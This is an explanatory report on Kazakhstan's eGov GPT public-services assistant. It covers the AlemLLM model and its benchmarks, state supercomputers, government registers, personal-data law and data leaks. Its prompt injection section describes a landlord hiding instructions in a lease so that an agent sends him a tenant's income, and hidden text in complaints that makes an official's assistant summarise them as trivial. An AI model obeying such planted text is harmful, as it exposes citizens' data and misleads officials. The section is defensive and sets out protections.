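AlemLLM has 247 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them, about 9%, on each token, whereas an ordinary model such as KazLLM uses all its parameters. AlemLLM can do this because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts. A small component called the router scores each expert for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their results. The division of labour among the experts emerges in training and often follows patterns that people find hard to name. The experts do not specialise in subjects such as tax or schooling.

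Astana Hub does not state how many experts AlemLLM has, but an invented example shows the proportions. Suppose every token uses the same 7 billion parameters, and the experts hold the other 240 billion. Of the 22 billion parameters used for a token, 15 billion would then come from the experts, or one sixteenth of the experts' total. The router might, for example, choose 4 of 64 experts in each layer.

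This saves a lot of computation. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, so AlemLLM needs about 44 billion operations per token and KazLLM about 140 billion. AlemLLM therefore uses less than a third as much computation per token as KazLLM, even though it is three and a half times as large.

Using only some of the experts for each token does not save memory, because the next token may need different ones. The router has to choose them first, and loading them from a disk then would take far longer than the calculation itself. With many users at once, nearly all the experts are in use anyway. If 100 people are each waiting for a token, and each token goes to one expert in sixteen at random, the chance that a particular expert is idle is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

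The whole model therefore has to sit in memory. Astana Hub lists a number format that takes two bytes per parameter:

247 billion × 2 bytes = 494 billion bytes, or 494 GB

The NVIDIA H200, the chip in Kazakhstan's supercomputers, has 141 GB of memory. The model takes up 494 GB, so it needs at least four of these chips, which leaves 70 GB free. It also needs memory for data on each conversation in progress, so Astana Hub's instructions split it across eight chips. Eight H200s would leave 634 GB for conversations. The instructions also include a setting that stores each parameter in one byte instead of two, which halves the model to 247 GB but may make it less accurate.

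| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Memory at two bytes each | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlemLLM | 247 billion | 22 billion | 494 GB | At least 4 |
| KazLLM | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 in practice |
| Sherkala | 8 billion | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1, mostly empty |

KazLLM would fit on one H200, but with only 1 GB of memory left for conversations. Sherkala fits on a good gaming computer. An assistant that can use several models could use a small one to sort incoming requests and reserve the large one for difficult cases, though NITEC has not said that eGov GPT does this.

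### Why Kazakh is difficult for language models

The main problem is a shortage of Kazakh text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 700 times the Kazakh text that Sherkala's developers used. Qazaq Tili, an association that promotes the Kazakh language, has since built a collection of 14 billion tokens in a joint project with OpenAI. More than 10 billion of them came from archives, museums, libraries and other sources, according to *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* (Omirgazy, 2026). Even this collection is less than a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1's training text. A rare legal term may appear only a handful of times in so little text, and El.kz (2026) reported frequent errors in legal terminology, among other areas.

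Each word form appears less often in this text because Kazakh adds endings to nouns where English uses separate words. *Mektep* means "school", and *mektepterińizden* means "from your schools", with one ending each for the plural, the owner and "from". Two numbers, six choices of owner (including none) and seven cases give 84 forms of a single noun, while English has "school" and "schools". The stem can also change, as in *mektebim* ("my school"), where the *p* becomes a *b*. A model trained on many examples of the common forms may still misinterpret a rare one, and a wrong ending can change "to the school" into "from the school".

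Language models process text as tokens, and a system designed mainly for English tends to split a long Kazakh word into many tokens. The same request therefore takes more tokens in Kazakh than in English, which makes it slower and more expensive to process.

Many people also mix Kazakh and Russian. A parent might write *shkolağa*, the Russian word for "school" with the Kazakh ending for "to". That form is not in Kazakh or Russian dictionaries, and it is rare in the formal texts that make up much of the training data. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by the mobile industry association GSMA, cites one of KazLLM's developers as saying that people in Kazakhstan often switch languages in mid-sentence and that the model had to understand this. The scores that Astana Hub published for KazLLM and AlemLLM do not cover mixed sentences.

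### How the models compare

Astana Hub tested AlemLLM and seven other models on the same six tests in three languages. The tests cover general knowledge, school science, arithmetic, reading comprehension, the likely continuation of a text, and the meaning of ambiguous sentences. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Model | Kazakh | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlemLLM | 82.6% | 84.8% | 92.1% |
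| Yi-Lightning | 81.2% | 83.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 84.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 80.8% | 86.2% |
| KazLLM (70 billion) | 76.6% | 74.8% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.5% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 63.9% | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| QwQ (32 billion) | 62.8% | 84.0% | 91.4% |

Every model did worse in Kazakh than in English. The gap was largest for QwQ, a small Chinese model that nearly matched AlemLLM in English but fell 29 points in Kazakh. The gap was only about 9 points for GPT-4o, so a strong general model can handle Kazakh fairly well without special training.

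ISSAI's work raised KazLLM's Kazakh score almost 13 points above that of the Llama model it came from, while its Russian score stayed about the same. Nearly all of the Kazakh gain came from better language skills, and in arithmetic KazLLM scored one point lower than Llama. KazLLM is the only model in the table that did better in Kazakh than in Russian.

The case for AlemLLM is weaker. It has the highest average in Kazakh, but only 1.4 points above Yi-Lightning, its probable base. It also gained 1.4 points in Russian and 1.2 in English, so the improvement was not specific to Kazakh. Yi-Lightning did better on two of the six Kazakh tests. If AlemLLM did start from Yi-Lightning, most of its ability in Kazakh came from 01.AI.

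AlemLLM's five-point lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from two tests, reading comprehension and ambiguous sentences. On the other four tests, both models average 85%. The reading result matters for public services because an assistant that looks up official rules has to understand the passages it finds. On that test in Kazakh, AlemLLM scored 72% and GPT-4o 55%, but DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download, scored 78%. El.kz reported in July 2025 that AlemLLM outperforms both ChatGPT and Gemini in Kazakh, but Astana Hub's results include no version of Gemini.

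The developer of the leading model ran these tests, which is normal in the industry but a reason for some caution. A more serious weakness is that ISSAI and several partner institutes translated most of the questions from English-language tests, using a mixture of machine and human translation. The Kazakh versions therefore contain a good deal of American school knowledge and nothing about Kazakhstan's laws.

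Researchers addressed part of this in 2025 with two tests. KazMMLU has 23,000 questions in Kazakh and Russian from educational materials, and it found that the strongest models it tested, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, still had much room to improve. Qorgau tests whether models respond safely to harmful requests in the two languages, and it found notable differences between models. Both results are now out of date because the companies have replaced every model tested.

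The newest published result, from September 2026, comes from tests that Qazaq Tili and OpenAI wrote directly in Kazakh. The tests cover grammar, natural speech, idioms, translation and safety, and include 500 questions on the history, traditions and culture of the Kazakh people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 35.92% on the 500 questions, according to Qazinform's *AI trained in Kazakh language and culture to help preserve historical heritage* (2026). That equals 179.6 questions, so the testers probably gave partial marks or averaged several attempts.

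A recent model's score of 36% supports the claim that foreign models know little about Kazakh culture. It doesn't show that AlemLLM knows more, because neither AlemLLM nor KazLLM has a published score on the same questions. The score is also weak evidence of how well a model would handle public services, since an assistant doesn't need to know wedding customs to register an address.

No published test compares AlemLLM with the frontier models of late 2026. The foreign models in Astana Hub's table date from 2024 and early 2025, and ISSAI says new models appear about every six months. AlemLLM led GPT-4o by five points in 2025, but the leading models have improved so much since then that they are very likely ahead of it now on such tests, including those in Kazakh.

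### Alem.Cloud and Al-Farabium

Kazakhstan has two state-backed supercomputers with NVIDIA H200 chips. One, Alem.Cloud, runs the assistant that the ministry showed in October. According to NITEC, its uses include training language models and running AI agents and government services. The other, Al-Farabium, is mainly for research. Scientists and students can use it to train models, analyse medical data and work on speech and image recognition.

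NITEC gives two pairs of world ranks for Alem.Cloud and Al-Farabium on the same page, 86th and 103rd at the top and 104th and 122nd further down. Both pairs refer to the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. The first pair almost certainly comes from the November 2025 list. Al-Farabium had opened only that October, at the Digital Bridge forum, and the government's April 2026 review, published when the November list was still the latest, also put Alem.Cloud 86th. NITEC labels the second pair "TOP500 2026", which could mean the June or November list. June is more likely because a drop of 18 or 19 places is plausible from one list to the next.

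| Supercomputer | Measured speed | Rank, November 2025 | Rank, 2026 (probably June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alem.Cloud | 20.48 petaflops | 86 | 104 |
| Al-Farabium | 17.93 petaflops | 103 | 122 |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The machines fell in the rankings because other countries and companies installed faster ones.

The ranking is a poor guide to how many citizens an assistant can serve, because the TOP500 measures how fast a computer solves a huge set of equations in high-precision arithmetic, while language models use low precision and often depend more on memory speed. But the figure can be used to estimate Alem.Cloud's size. An H200 chip reaches at most 67 teraflops in high-precision arithmetic, so a machine that reaches 20.48 petaflops (20,480 teraflops) must have at least 306 of them. At eight chips per copy, that is enough to run 38 copies of AlemLLM if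 the machine did nothing else. Each copy can handle many conversations at once, so a shortage of chips probably isn't what limits eGov GPT to 50 services, though the share of the machine available to the assistant is unknown.

### How much of this is sovereign

NITEC calls these machines "sovereign computing infrastructure", and the April review describes them as a bet on technological independence. The review specifically claims only that Alem.Cloud lets the country process critical data within its own systems. Whether the broader claim of independence is true depends on the part of the system in question.

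Kazakhstan depends most on other countries for the chips. NVIDIA, an American company, has its H200 chips made in Taiwan. Chips already in Astana will keep working whatever happens abroad, but to replace them or add more, Kazakhstan needs NVIDIA to sell and the US government to allow the export. Data Center Valley, a much larger complex planned in Ekibastuz, would not remove this dependence. It could reach 1 gigawatt, and customers have already reserved all 215 megawatts of the first phase. But the ministry wants it to host international companies, including NVIDIA's partners, so much of the new capacity would be in Kazakhstan but outside the state's control.

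The base models are also foreign: American for KazLLM and Sherkala and probably Chinese for AlemLLM. Their developers can't switch off copies that others have downloaded, which limits the risk, but Kazakhstan still depends on foreign companies for successors to these models. Alem.Cloud has at least about 300 chips. That minimum is nearly five times what ISSAI had, but Meta used more than 50 times as many for Llama. A team in Astana could adapt the next good base model within months, but it could not make one of the same quality. If foreign companies stopped publishing their best models, Kazakhstan's would fall behind.

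El.kz argued that a model also shapes its users' view of the world, and that a model built on foreign data spreads foreign values. This concern is fair, but it applies to the national models too. ISSAI's 150 billion tokens amount to about 1% of the text Llama had already been trained on. The added text has more influence than its share suggests, because it came after Llama's original training and was followed by fine-tuning, but most of KazLLM's information about the world still comes from text Meta selected.

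ISSAI chose and cleaned nearly all the training text it added, and could tell an auditor what is in it. Nobody has published what AlemLLM's training data contains, so outsiders cannot check which laws, court decisions or official letters the model learned from. Citizens' own data is separate from the training data, and the state requires official data to stay on servers in Kazakhstan.

The claim is strongest for day-to-day operation. The law on artificial intelligence makes NITEC responsible for building and running the National AI Platform, and Alem.Cloud is in Kazakhstan. If a foreign company raised its prices, changed its terms or left the market, AlemLLM would keep working. This is probably the most valuable kind of independence for a public service, since a sudden loss of access would do far more immediate harm than a gradual loss of quality.

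ISSAI points out that a model in public use also needs engineers to review its mistakes, decide which ones matter and release corrected versions. ISSAI gained this experience with KazLLM but had no further role in developing it. The institute also estimates that Kazakhstan spends only about 0.2% of GDP on research and development, compared with more than 1% in fast-growing middle-income countries.

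### The case for local models and the case for foreign ones

Bagdat Mussin, the former digital minister who now heads the telecom company Kazakhtelecom, compares a base model to a power plant. In Orda.kz's *Bagdat Musin Explains Why KazLLM Is Not «Kazakhstan's ChatGPT»*, he argues that a national model provides infrastructure for domestic products, reduces dependence and keeps data under control. ISSAI adds that a country learns how the technology works only by building it. According to El.kz, the ministry argues that citizens should get the same service in Kazakh as in Russian, so AlemGPT has to know the terms and style of Kazakh official documents.

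The language argument for a Kazakh model was good in 2024. The Llama model that ISSAI started from scored 64% in Kazakh and 84% in English, so an assistant built on it would have served Kazakh speakers clearly worse than English speakers. The argument was weaker by 2025, when Yi-Lightning and DeepSeek R1 both scored about 80% in Kazakh. OpenAI is now working to close the remaining gap with Kazakhstan's own material. Its project with Qazaq Tili has 12,000 hours of cleaned recordings, and Qazinform reported that transcription models adapted to Kazakh reach 98% accuracy.

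Supporters of foreign models can also cite their popularity. *Made in Kazakhstan* (Barnes, 2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini were far more popular in Kazakhstan than local alternatives. A student at an ISSAI lecture Barnes attended in Almaty said that KazLLM was better than ChatGPT on Kazakh culture and traditions. Both observations may well be right, because most people rarely ask a chatbot about traditions.

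A stronger reason to prefer the best available model is that eGov GPT has to operate other software as well as answer questions. Leading models have improved rapidly at this, but none of the six tests that Astana Hub published measures it. Selecting the wrong child in an application is a worse error than writing stiff Kazakh.

Kazakhstan could run a strong foreign model on Alem.Cloud, though much of the debate considers only a national model in Astana or a better one on an American server. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 GB at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single server with eight H200s. Citizens' data would stay in the country, and no foreign company could cut off the service. By Astana Hub's own figures, R1 scored within three points of AlemLLM in Kazakh, and newer downloadable models are much better than R1.

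With this option, the state would have less influence over what the model learned, and a Chinese or American developer's choices might show in its answers on history or politics. That matters for a school tutor but hardly at all for registering an address. Kazakhstan would also gain less of the experience that ISSAI values, although it could still gain a good part of it by adapting and running a foreign model.

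For public services, the third option looks better than relying on AlemLLM alone, and eGov GPT's design allows it. NITEC may already be doing this, since the ministry has not named the models on Alem.Cloud. NITEC could check the choice with a small test. It would give AlemLLM and several newer downloadable models the same few thousand requests in Kazakh, Russian and a mixture of the two, then count how many correct applications each model prepares.

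## Government databases and personal data

eGov GPT needs records from other parts of the state to complete a service, whichever language model it uses. Access to those records saves people work but also creates another way for their data to leak.

### Registers, the gateway and Smart Data Ukimet

Citizens can already see many of these records in their personal account on the portal. According to eGov.kz's February 2024 guide, *Personal Account on eGov. Functionality and features*, the account shows a person's identity documents, address, marriage, children, property, cars, benefits, clinic, unpaid fines and place in the queues for kindergarten and housing. The portal takes this data directly from the responsible agencies' systems, and its support staff cannot view or correct a person's file. Someone with a wrong fine has to contact the Interior Ministry or the Prosecutor General's Office,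 and someone registered at the wrong clinic has to contact the clinic.

An agent that uses the same sources will have the same gaps. A child's details reach the account only if the registry office's record includes the parents' identification numbers. If those numbers are missing, the agent may find no child to transfer, even if the parent explains the situation clearly in the chat.

The Republic of Kazakhstan's Digital Code (2026), in force since July, makes certain databases "national registers", the single reliable source for the facts they contain. Agencies must take those facts directly from the register and may not ask citizens for documents that prove them. This suits an AI agent because only one address counts as correct. However, an error in the register reaches every service that relies on it.

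Agencies exchange these records through the e-government gateway. One agency's system sends a request about a person in a standard format, the gateway passes it to the system that holds the record, and the answer returns the same way. Private companies connect through a separate external gateway. Since the end of 2019, the state has run Smart Bridge, an online catalogue that helps agencies and companies set up these connections.

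Madiyev told the August session that the gateway had handled more than 19 billion transactions in a year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's office. That is about 600 a second, or more than 900 a year per inhabitant. People don't apply for that many services, so nearly all of this traffic must be systems querying one another, and the figure doesn't show how many services people receive. Madiyev also said that a new gateway had raised maximum capacity 2.5 times and that the load grows by 25% a year. At that rate, growth would use up the extra capacity in about four years, or sooner if agents make more queries per service than ordinary forms do.

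Smart Data Ukimet, the state's analytics system, works on copies of government databases. NITEC's *Smart Data Ukimet* describes a "data lake", a large common store, with data from more than 120 government databases and over 80 analytical uses. An older NITEC description mentions just over 100 databases, which the system copied every day. The pilot began on 15 May 2025, according to eGov.kz. Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Mandates Use of Domestic Messaging App in State Institutions* reports that the government then planned to connect its information systems by 1 December.

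A daily copy is a poor source for completing an application because it would still show the old address of a parent who registered a new one that morning. Smart Data Ukimet is better suited to finding people who may qualify for help but haven't applied. Its main product, the Digital Family Card, creates a social profile of each household. According to the government's April review, the card uses more than 30 databases, with information on income, family members and housing, and families that seem to qualify for a benefit get a text message.

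NITEC says the data lake combines data in depersonalised form, but to send a text message to a particular family, some part of the system must link the family's profile to a telephone number. The usual method is to replace each identification number with a code and store the key separately. This stops analysts from browsing named people's records, but it does not protect against whoever controls the key. A profile that lists a street, an income and five children may also identify a family without the key.

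### QazTech and the risk of a single platform

Government agencies used to commission their own information systems, which often duplicated one another. QazTech, which the government launched on 27 June 2024, gives them six shared modules: cloud computing, development tools, ready-made screen elements, user identity, data exchange and security. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Implementation of the President's Instructions* gives the reasons for moving to one platform as less duplication, less wasted money and better security.

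President Tokayev's decree of December 2025 banned government agencies and quasi-government companies from creating new information systems outside QazTech as of 1 January 2026, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan to suspend creation of new info systems by government agencies* (2025). If a system can't be built there for technical reasons, the government must take the case to a presidential commission. The president's administration oversees the ban, according to Fayzulina's *Toqayev Approved New Digitalization Rules*.

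Agencies moved to QazTech as their common development environment on 1 April 2026, and they have two years to migrate their older systems. Madiyev gave these figures in August:

| Systems | Number |
|---|---|
| Due to migrate in 2026 | 39 |
| Of these, near completion | 36 |
| Of these, fully working on QazTech | 10 |
| In development or migration outside the plan | 25 |

The groups of 36 and 10 systems add up to more than 39, so at least seven systems must be in both. Only about a quarter of the systems due this year were fully working on QazTech, although the official headline was that all state bodies had transferred to it. On the day of Madiyev's report, Prime Minister Bektenov ordered agencies to speed up the migration, according to Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026).

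New systems seem to be arriving faster. According to the April review, QazTech cut development time from several years to between 6 and 18 months. By August, Madiyev spoke of weeks and months, and he credited "vibe-coding", in which a developer describes what a program should do and a language model writes it. Developers who use this method may read less of the code, which makes the security tests before launch more important.

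An assistant benefits mainly from consistency across systems. If every system handles identity and data exchange the same way, NITEC can write a connection once and reuse it for the next service. Security staff can also fix a flaw once in a shared component instead of separately in dozens of programs.

Reliability may improve too. Madiyev said that failures had practically stopped after systems moved to QazTech, but his one example was first-grade enrolment, which had been running on it for less than two months. An invented calculation shows why he could be right. Suppose a request needs five separate systems, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others:

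0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

The request could not be completed for about 44 hours a year. If all five systems ran on one platform that worked 99.9% of the time and had no other faults, that would fall to about 9 hours, but every other service on the platform would also be down during those hours.

Kazakhstan has already experienced this, because so many services depend on the gateway and the main registers. NITEC's planned overnight maintenance on 6 June 2026 affected the gateway, the registers of people and companies, and the payment system. The State Revenue Committee (2026) warned that its tax services might go down too. An earlier, more serious failure at the government's server centre stopped public services online, at the service centres and at banks, according to an undated statement by NITEC. Citizens could not go to a counter instead, because the staff there use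 the same databases.

Separate systems also fail. On 9 April 2026, a fault stopped service centres across Kazakhstan from issuing identification numbers and temporary residence permits to foreigners, according to Orda.kz's *System Outage Leaves Foreigners Without IIN and Residence Permit Services in Kazakhstan*. The official statement referred to repairs on a state body's side and did not mention QazTech.

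A single platform probably makes ordinary requests more likely to succeed but the worst outages more severe. It also leaves fewer weak systems to attack, although anyone who breaks into the shared one can reach more data. NITEC can limit the damage by installing updates at a few agencies at a time and keeping a second site ready. Service centres would also need a way to accept applications when the databases are down.

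### Who may look at a citizen's records

When a citizen signs in and applies for a service, the Digital Code accepts this as sufficient evidence that they wish to receive it. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Personal Data and their Protection* (2013) lists cases in which agencies do not need consent, including law enforcement, court proceedings, official statistics and tax administration.

Private companies generally need a citizen's consent. They request it through the state's access-control service, and the citizen receives a text message from the number 1414. On its customer page *State Service For Personal Data Access Control (KDP)*, the insurer Neftyanaya Strakhovaya Kompaniya tells customers to reply "Yes".

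Since 12 July 2026 companies have faced stricter rules when they obtain records through the digital documents service in the state's mobile app. EY's *New Rules on Third-Party Access to Digital Records* (2026) describes two methods. The citizen can create a six-digit code or a QR code, valid for at most one minute, and show it to the company. Alternatively, the company can start the request, and the citizen receives a one-time password and gives it to the company. The company needs new confirmation every time, and the citizen gets a text message about each request.

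The one-time password is the weaker method. In August the ministry advised people not to share SMS verification codes with anyone, yet this procedure requires them to give one to a company. A fraudster can exploit the confusion by calling and claiming to be from an insurer.

The April review says that people can see in the eGov app who has requested their data and withdraw permission with one click. But under the law on personal data, a person may not withdraw consent while they have an unfulfilled obligation, which could include an unpaid loan. Withdrawing consent also doesn't by itself delete copies that a company already has.

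Loginov reported in *Kazakhstanis Will See Who Requested Their Data Through eGov* that from 12 July, citizens would see each state body's request for their data in their personal eGov account, which they could not do before. The account would also show every application, its stage and the actions taken so far. Fraudsters have used other people's digital signatures to take out loans, and citizens who suspect that theirs has been stolen can block it in the account at once.

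The log may still have gaps. The law on personal data exempts law enforcement, the courts and the statistics service from connecting to the state's access-control service, but the Digital Code's rule on logging has no such exemption, so it is unclear whether a police query would appear. It is also unclear how the log handles lookups by eGov GPT. If it records them only under an agency's name, a citizen can't tell whether an official was looking at the file or the assistant was filling in a form. An entry that named the assistant and linked to the application would solve this.

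### What a conversation adds to the record

People may reveal more personal information in a chat than a form requires. According to eGov.kz in 2024, the portal's history of requests contained the service, its number, the date, the status and the result. In a chat, a mother may also explain that she is changing her son's school because she is getting divorced or because other pupils bully him. The conversation then contains this information, even though the school doesn't need it and the application has no field for it.

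The law on personal data prohibits processing more data than the purpose requires. Designers can easily follow this rule with fixed fields, but it is much harder with a text box because people decide what to type.

Records the agent fetches may end up in the conversation, since the model receives them as text. A complete archive of conversations would then duplicate parts of the population register, and the people who maintain the assistant could read it. They need some conversations to find mistakes, but they could replace names and numbers with placeholders, delete the text after a few weeks and keep a separate log of which databases the agent consulted.

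The ministry has not published how long it keeps eGov GPT conversations or who can read them. Citizens can ask for deletion under the Digital Code, but the state may refuse if it needs the data to provide public services. How far that exception applies to old chats will depend on whether officials consider them necessary.

On 26 August, Konyashkin said that government employees cannot use AI models that process data on servers outside Kazakhstan, Birbayeva reported. They can use models on a state supercomputer to summarise letters, analyse requests, prepare reports and translate. A year earlier, Tokayev had ordered officials to move messages containing citizens' personal data from foreign platforms to the domestic app Aitu, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan to shift all state comms with personal data to domestic app* (2025).

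As Konyashkin described it, the rule concerns the location of the servers, so it would allow a foreign model that runs in Astana. It applies to officials but not to citizens, who still send what they type to an American company when they use the version of eGov AI inside ChatGPT. Local processing also does not protect records from people in Kazakhstan with valid passwords, and official accounts of recent leaks repeatedly mention such people.

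### Audits and leaks

In January, Madiyev told the government that audits had found that state bodies often violated information security requirements, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan. He reminded the heads of these bodies that they are personally responsible for leaks of citizens' data. The official summary does not include the number of bodies audited or the rules those bodies broke, so the finding can't be used to judge how exposed any particular database is.

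Seven months before that session, someone published a file with 16.3 million records on people in Kazakhstan, a country of about 20 million. The file contained names, identification numbers, birth dates, home and work addresses and more than 17 million telephone numbers, according to Orda.kz's *Data Leak Exposes Personal Information of Over 16 Million Kazakhstanis*.

The ministry initially thought the data may have come from private systems, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Probes Massive Data Leak Involving 16 Million Citizens*. The Astana Times' *What We Know about Data Leak Affecting 16 Million Kazakh Citizens* reports the ministry's later account, which followed a joint inspection with the National Security Committee and the State Technical Service. The ministry said that nobody had broken into government systems. It said the file contained information from 2022 that came from earlier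 leaks, and that people with official access to the systems had added some of it.

It later said that someone had extracted much of the information in 2022, possibly using legitimate access or shared or stolen login details, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Examines Data Leak Claim Involving 15 Million People* (2026).

The 2022 date is doubtful for at least part of the file. Orda.kz reported that some records had been updated as recently as 2024. The Health Ministry said that any data from medical systems dated from before 1 April 2024, which would be a strange cut-off if all the data were from 2022. The file was most likely a compilation, with much of the data from 2022 and some newer.

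It is plausible that no hack took place, but this is only limited reassurance because the ministry itself says insiders misused their access. The criminal case was still open in April 2026. The Interior Ministry also sees insiders as the main problem. One of its cybercrime officials counted more than 40 major breaches in 2025 and said that employees of private companies sell data, according to Tengrinews.kz's *Weakest link* (2025).

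Around June 2026, police seized a database on nearly 16 million people from employees of a debt collection agency in the Zhetysu region. In August, an anonymous seller offered what he claimed was data on 15 million people from a hack of eGov, for 0.5 bitcoin, or about $32,000. The ministry and other agencies examined the files and found no breach of eGov, as Abdykamit reported in *Digital Ministry Comments on Alleged Leak of 15 Million Kazakhstanis' Data*. They described the material as assorted files and images rather than an export from the portal.

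Arithmetic supports the ministry's remark that the file's stated size and contents contradict each other. The seller advertised 47 million rows in 2.7 gigabytes, or about 57 bytes per row, roughly enough for a name and a telephone number. Even if he had compressed the text as tightly as the 2025 file, each row would expand to only about 500 bytes. A single document scan usually takes up hundreds of thousands of bytes, so the file could not contain scans for 15 million people.

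The ministry also argued, less convincingly, that eGov has no database of passport scans in the form the seller described. eGov.kz's 2024 guide invited users to upload scans of important documents to their personal accounts, so the portal probably did hold some scans, even if the seller never had them.

After the new Constitution guaranteed the protection of personal data, Madiyev proposed masking data and banning extraction from state databases except in cases defined by law, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan to Strengthen Protection of Citizens' Personal Data*. He also wants operators to tell citizens about breaches and is considering criminal liability for large ones. The limit on extraction looks the most useful of these proposals, since a person who can view only one record at a time will find it much harder to assemble a file on 16 million people.

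### Prompt injection

Limits on what staff can copy do not stop an attacker from getting an AI agent to pass on data. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads for another purpose. The model receives its developer's instructions, the citizen's request and any documents as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to follow only the instructions it should, but instructions and information are not strictly separated, so the model may treat a sentence in a document as a command.

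Suppose a tenant wants to register an address and gives an AI agent the lease her landlord sent her. The landlord has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, to include her workplace and income in the notice that goes back to him. The tenant can't see the instruction, but the model reads it with the rest of the lease. If the agent can look up these details and write freely in the notice, the landlord may get them without breaking into any system.

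The attack needs private data, text from someone untrustworthy and a way to send the data out, and an assistant for public services can easily have all three. Better training makes models harder to fool but doesn't guarantee that they will ignore every hidden command, so the surest protection is ordinary software around the model. If that software allows only a name and an address in the landlord's notice, the income stays private even when the model follows his command. Running the model in Astana doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker only has to get the model to read a document.

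Attackers may find tools for officials more attractive than the citizens' assistant, which should have access to only one family's records at a time. The assistant in eOtinish, the petitions system, reads text submitted by thousands of people. An instruction hidden in a serious complaint could make the assistant summarize it as trivial, though an official who opened the original would notice. NITEC is also working on connecting this assistant to Smart Data Ukimet. The more data the assistant can reach, the more a successful prompt injection could expose, unless the system separates the part that reads complaints from the part that searches databases.

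Agents can also pass an injection to one another, since one agent's output is often the next one's input. The government wants ministries to connect their citizen-facing agents to eGov GPT, so an injection into a poorly protected agent at one ministry could spread to the others.

No hidden-instruction attacks on eGov GPT are publicly known, nor are any results from tests for them. Kazakhstan has a programme through which outside researchers report flaws in e-government systems, but in August 2024 the head of the ministry's information security committee said they were unpaid. Paying them to look for hidden-instruction attacks would cost little compared with another leak.

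## Services covered, use and the new service centres

On 24 November 2026, eGov GPT offered 55 public services, about 4% of the more than 1,300 in the state's catalogue. Гани (2026) gave this count, the latest, in *Бектенов потребовал перевести переписку чиновников в Aitu* ("Bektenov Demands That Officials Move Their Messages to Aitu"). In January, Tengrinews had reported that citizens and businesses would get all full-cycle services on one platform.

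### Counts and targets

The list grew by 15 services between April and August and has barely grown since. Madiyev reported 51 services on 6 October, according to Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026) ("About 150 Services Will Be Available Through eGov GPT by the End of the Year").

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Services available | Target for the end of 2026 |
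|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1 April | Mun | 35, under the name AlemGPT | None known |
| 11 August | Madiyev and Bektenov | 50, about 30% of applications | 150 services, 70% of applications |
| 26 August | Konyashkin | 50 | "At least another 150" |
| 6 October | Madiyev | 51 | 150 services, 80% of traffic |
| 24 November | Гани, on a government session | 55 | 75–80% of eGov services |

NITEC added five services in the 15 weeks from 11 August to 24 November, or one every three weeks. To reach 150 by 31 December, it would have to add 95 in just over five weeks, or about 18 a week. It will very likely miss the target unless it has a large batch ready for release. Delays in migrating to QazTech do not seem to explain the slow pace. Madiyev said in October that agencies had completed 92% of this year's migration plan, but eGov GPT had gained only one service since August.

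Birbayeva's August article has "another 150", which would mean a total of 200. This is probably a slip, because Bektenov had ordered an increase to 150 two weeks earlier, and Madiyev repeated 150 as the total in October.

The share of demand that these 150 services should cover has changed too, from 70% in August to 80% in October. The November promise of "75–80% of eGov services" would mean about 1,000 services if taken literally, so it almost certainly also refers to a share of requests. Madiyev also gave goals of making 40% of all services AI-based by 2028 and halving the time it takes people to get services by 2029. He did not define an AI-based service, which could be anything from a full application by chat to a program that sorts incoming letters.

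The number of services in the chat is also an imperfect measure of progress, because nobody needs an assistant to apply for a benefit that the state pays without an application. In August Bektenov told the ministry to list services that the state could deliver instantly, as it already does with benefits for mothers of large families, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy*.

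### Fifty services at 30%, ten services at 80%

Madiyev said that the 50 services were the most in demand and accounted for about 30% of citizens' applications. Two weeks later, Konyashkin said that the top ten services accounted for 79–80% of all traffic from citizens. These percentages cannot be shares of the same total, because the 50 most requested services include the top ten and must therefore have at least as large a share.

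Konyashkin may have used a different total. Birbayeva's article quotes him just after a figure on visits to Public Service Centres, so he may have meant requests made there. Or he may have meant visits to the portal, where many people only look something up.

Another possibility is that the first 50 services are not the most requested ones, and the government's own targets give this some support. The first 50 average 0.6% of applications each. For 150 services to cover 80%, the next 100 would have to add 50 percentage points, or 0.5% each. Such a small drop is implausible if the first 50 are the most requested, because demand varies widely between services. Far more people need to register an address than to license a pharmacy, for example. eGov GPT therefore probably still lacks some of the most popular services. If so, NITEC could raise the share quickly by adding a few of them, even if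 it falls well short of 150.

### What people can and cannot do

Officials have given examples of the services in eGov GPT but not a full list. The table lists these examples alongside other services the government has recently changed.

| Task | Where people can do it | Through eGov GPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Register a home address | Online | Yes, Madiyev's example |
| Enrol a child who is starting school | Online | Yes, Madiyev's example |
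| Get a certificate or digital signature | Terminals in the new offices | Probably, since the assistant guides visitors there |
| Apply for an identity card or passport | Document terminals in the new offices | Unclear |
| Register a vehicle for the first time | Online | Unclear |
| Get a cadastral passport for a property | Online | Unclear |
| Register a company | The eGov Business app | Unclear |
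| Get a work permit as a labour migrant | Online only | Unclear |
| Connect a business to water or power | Through the utility company | No known example |

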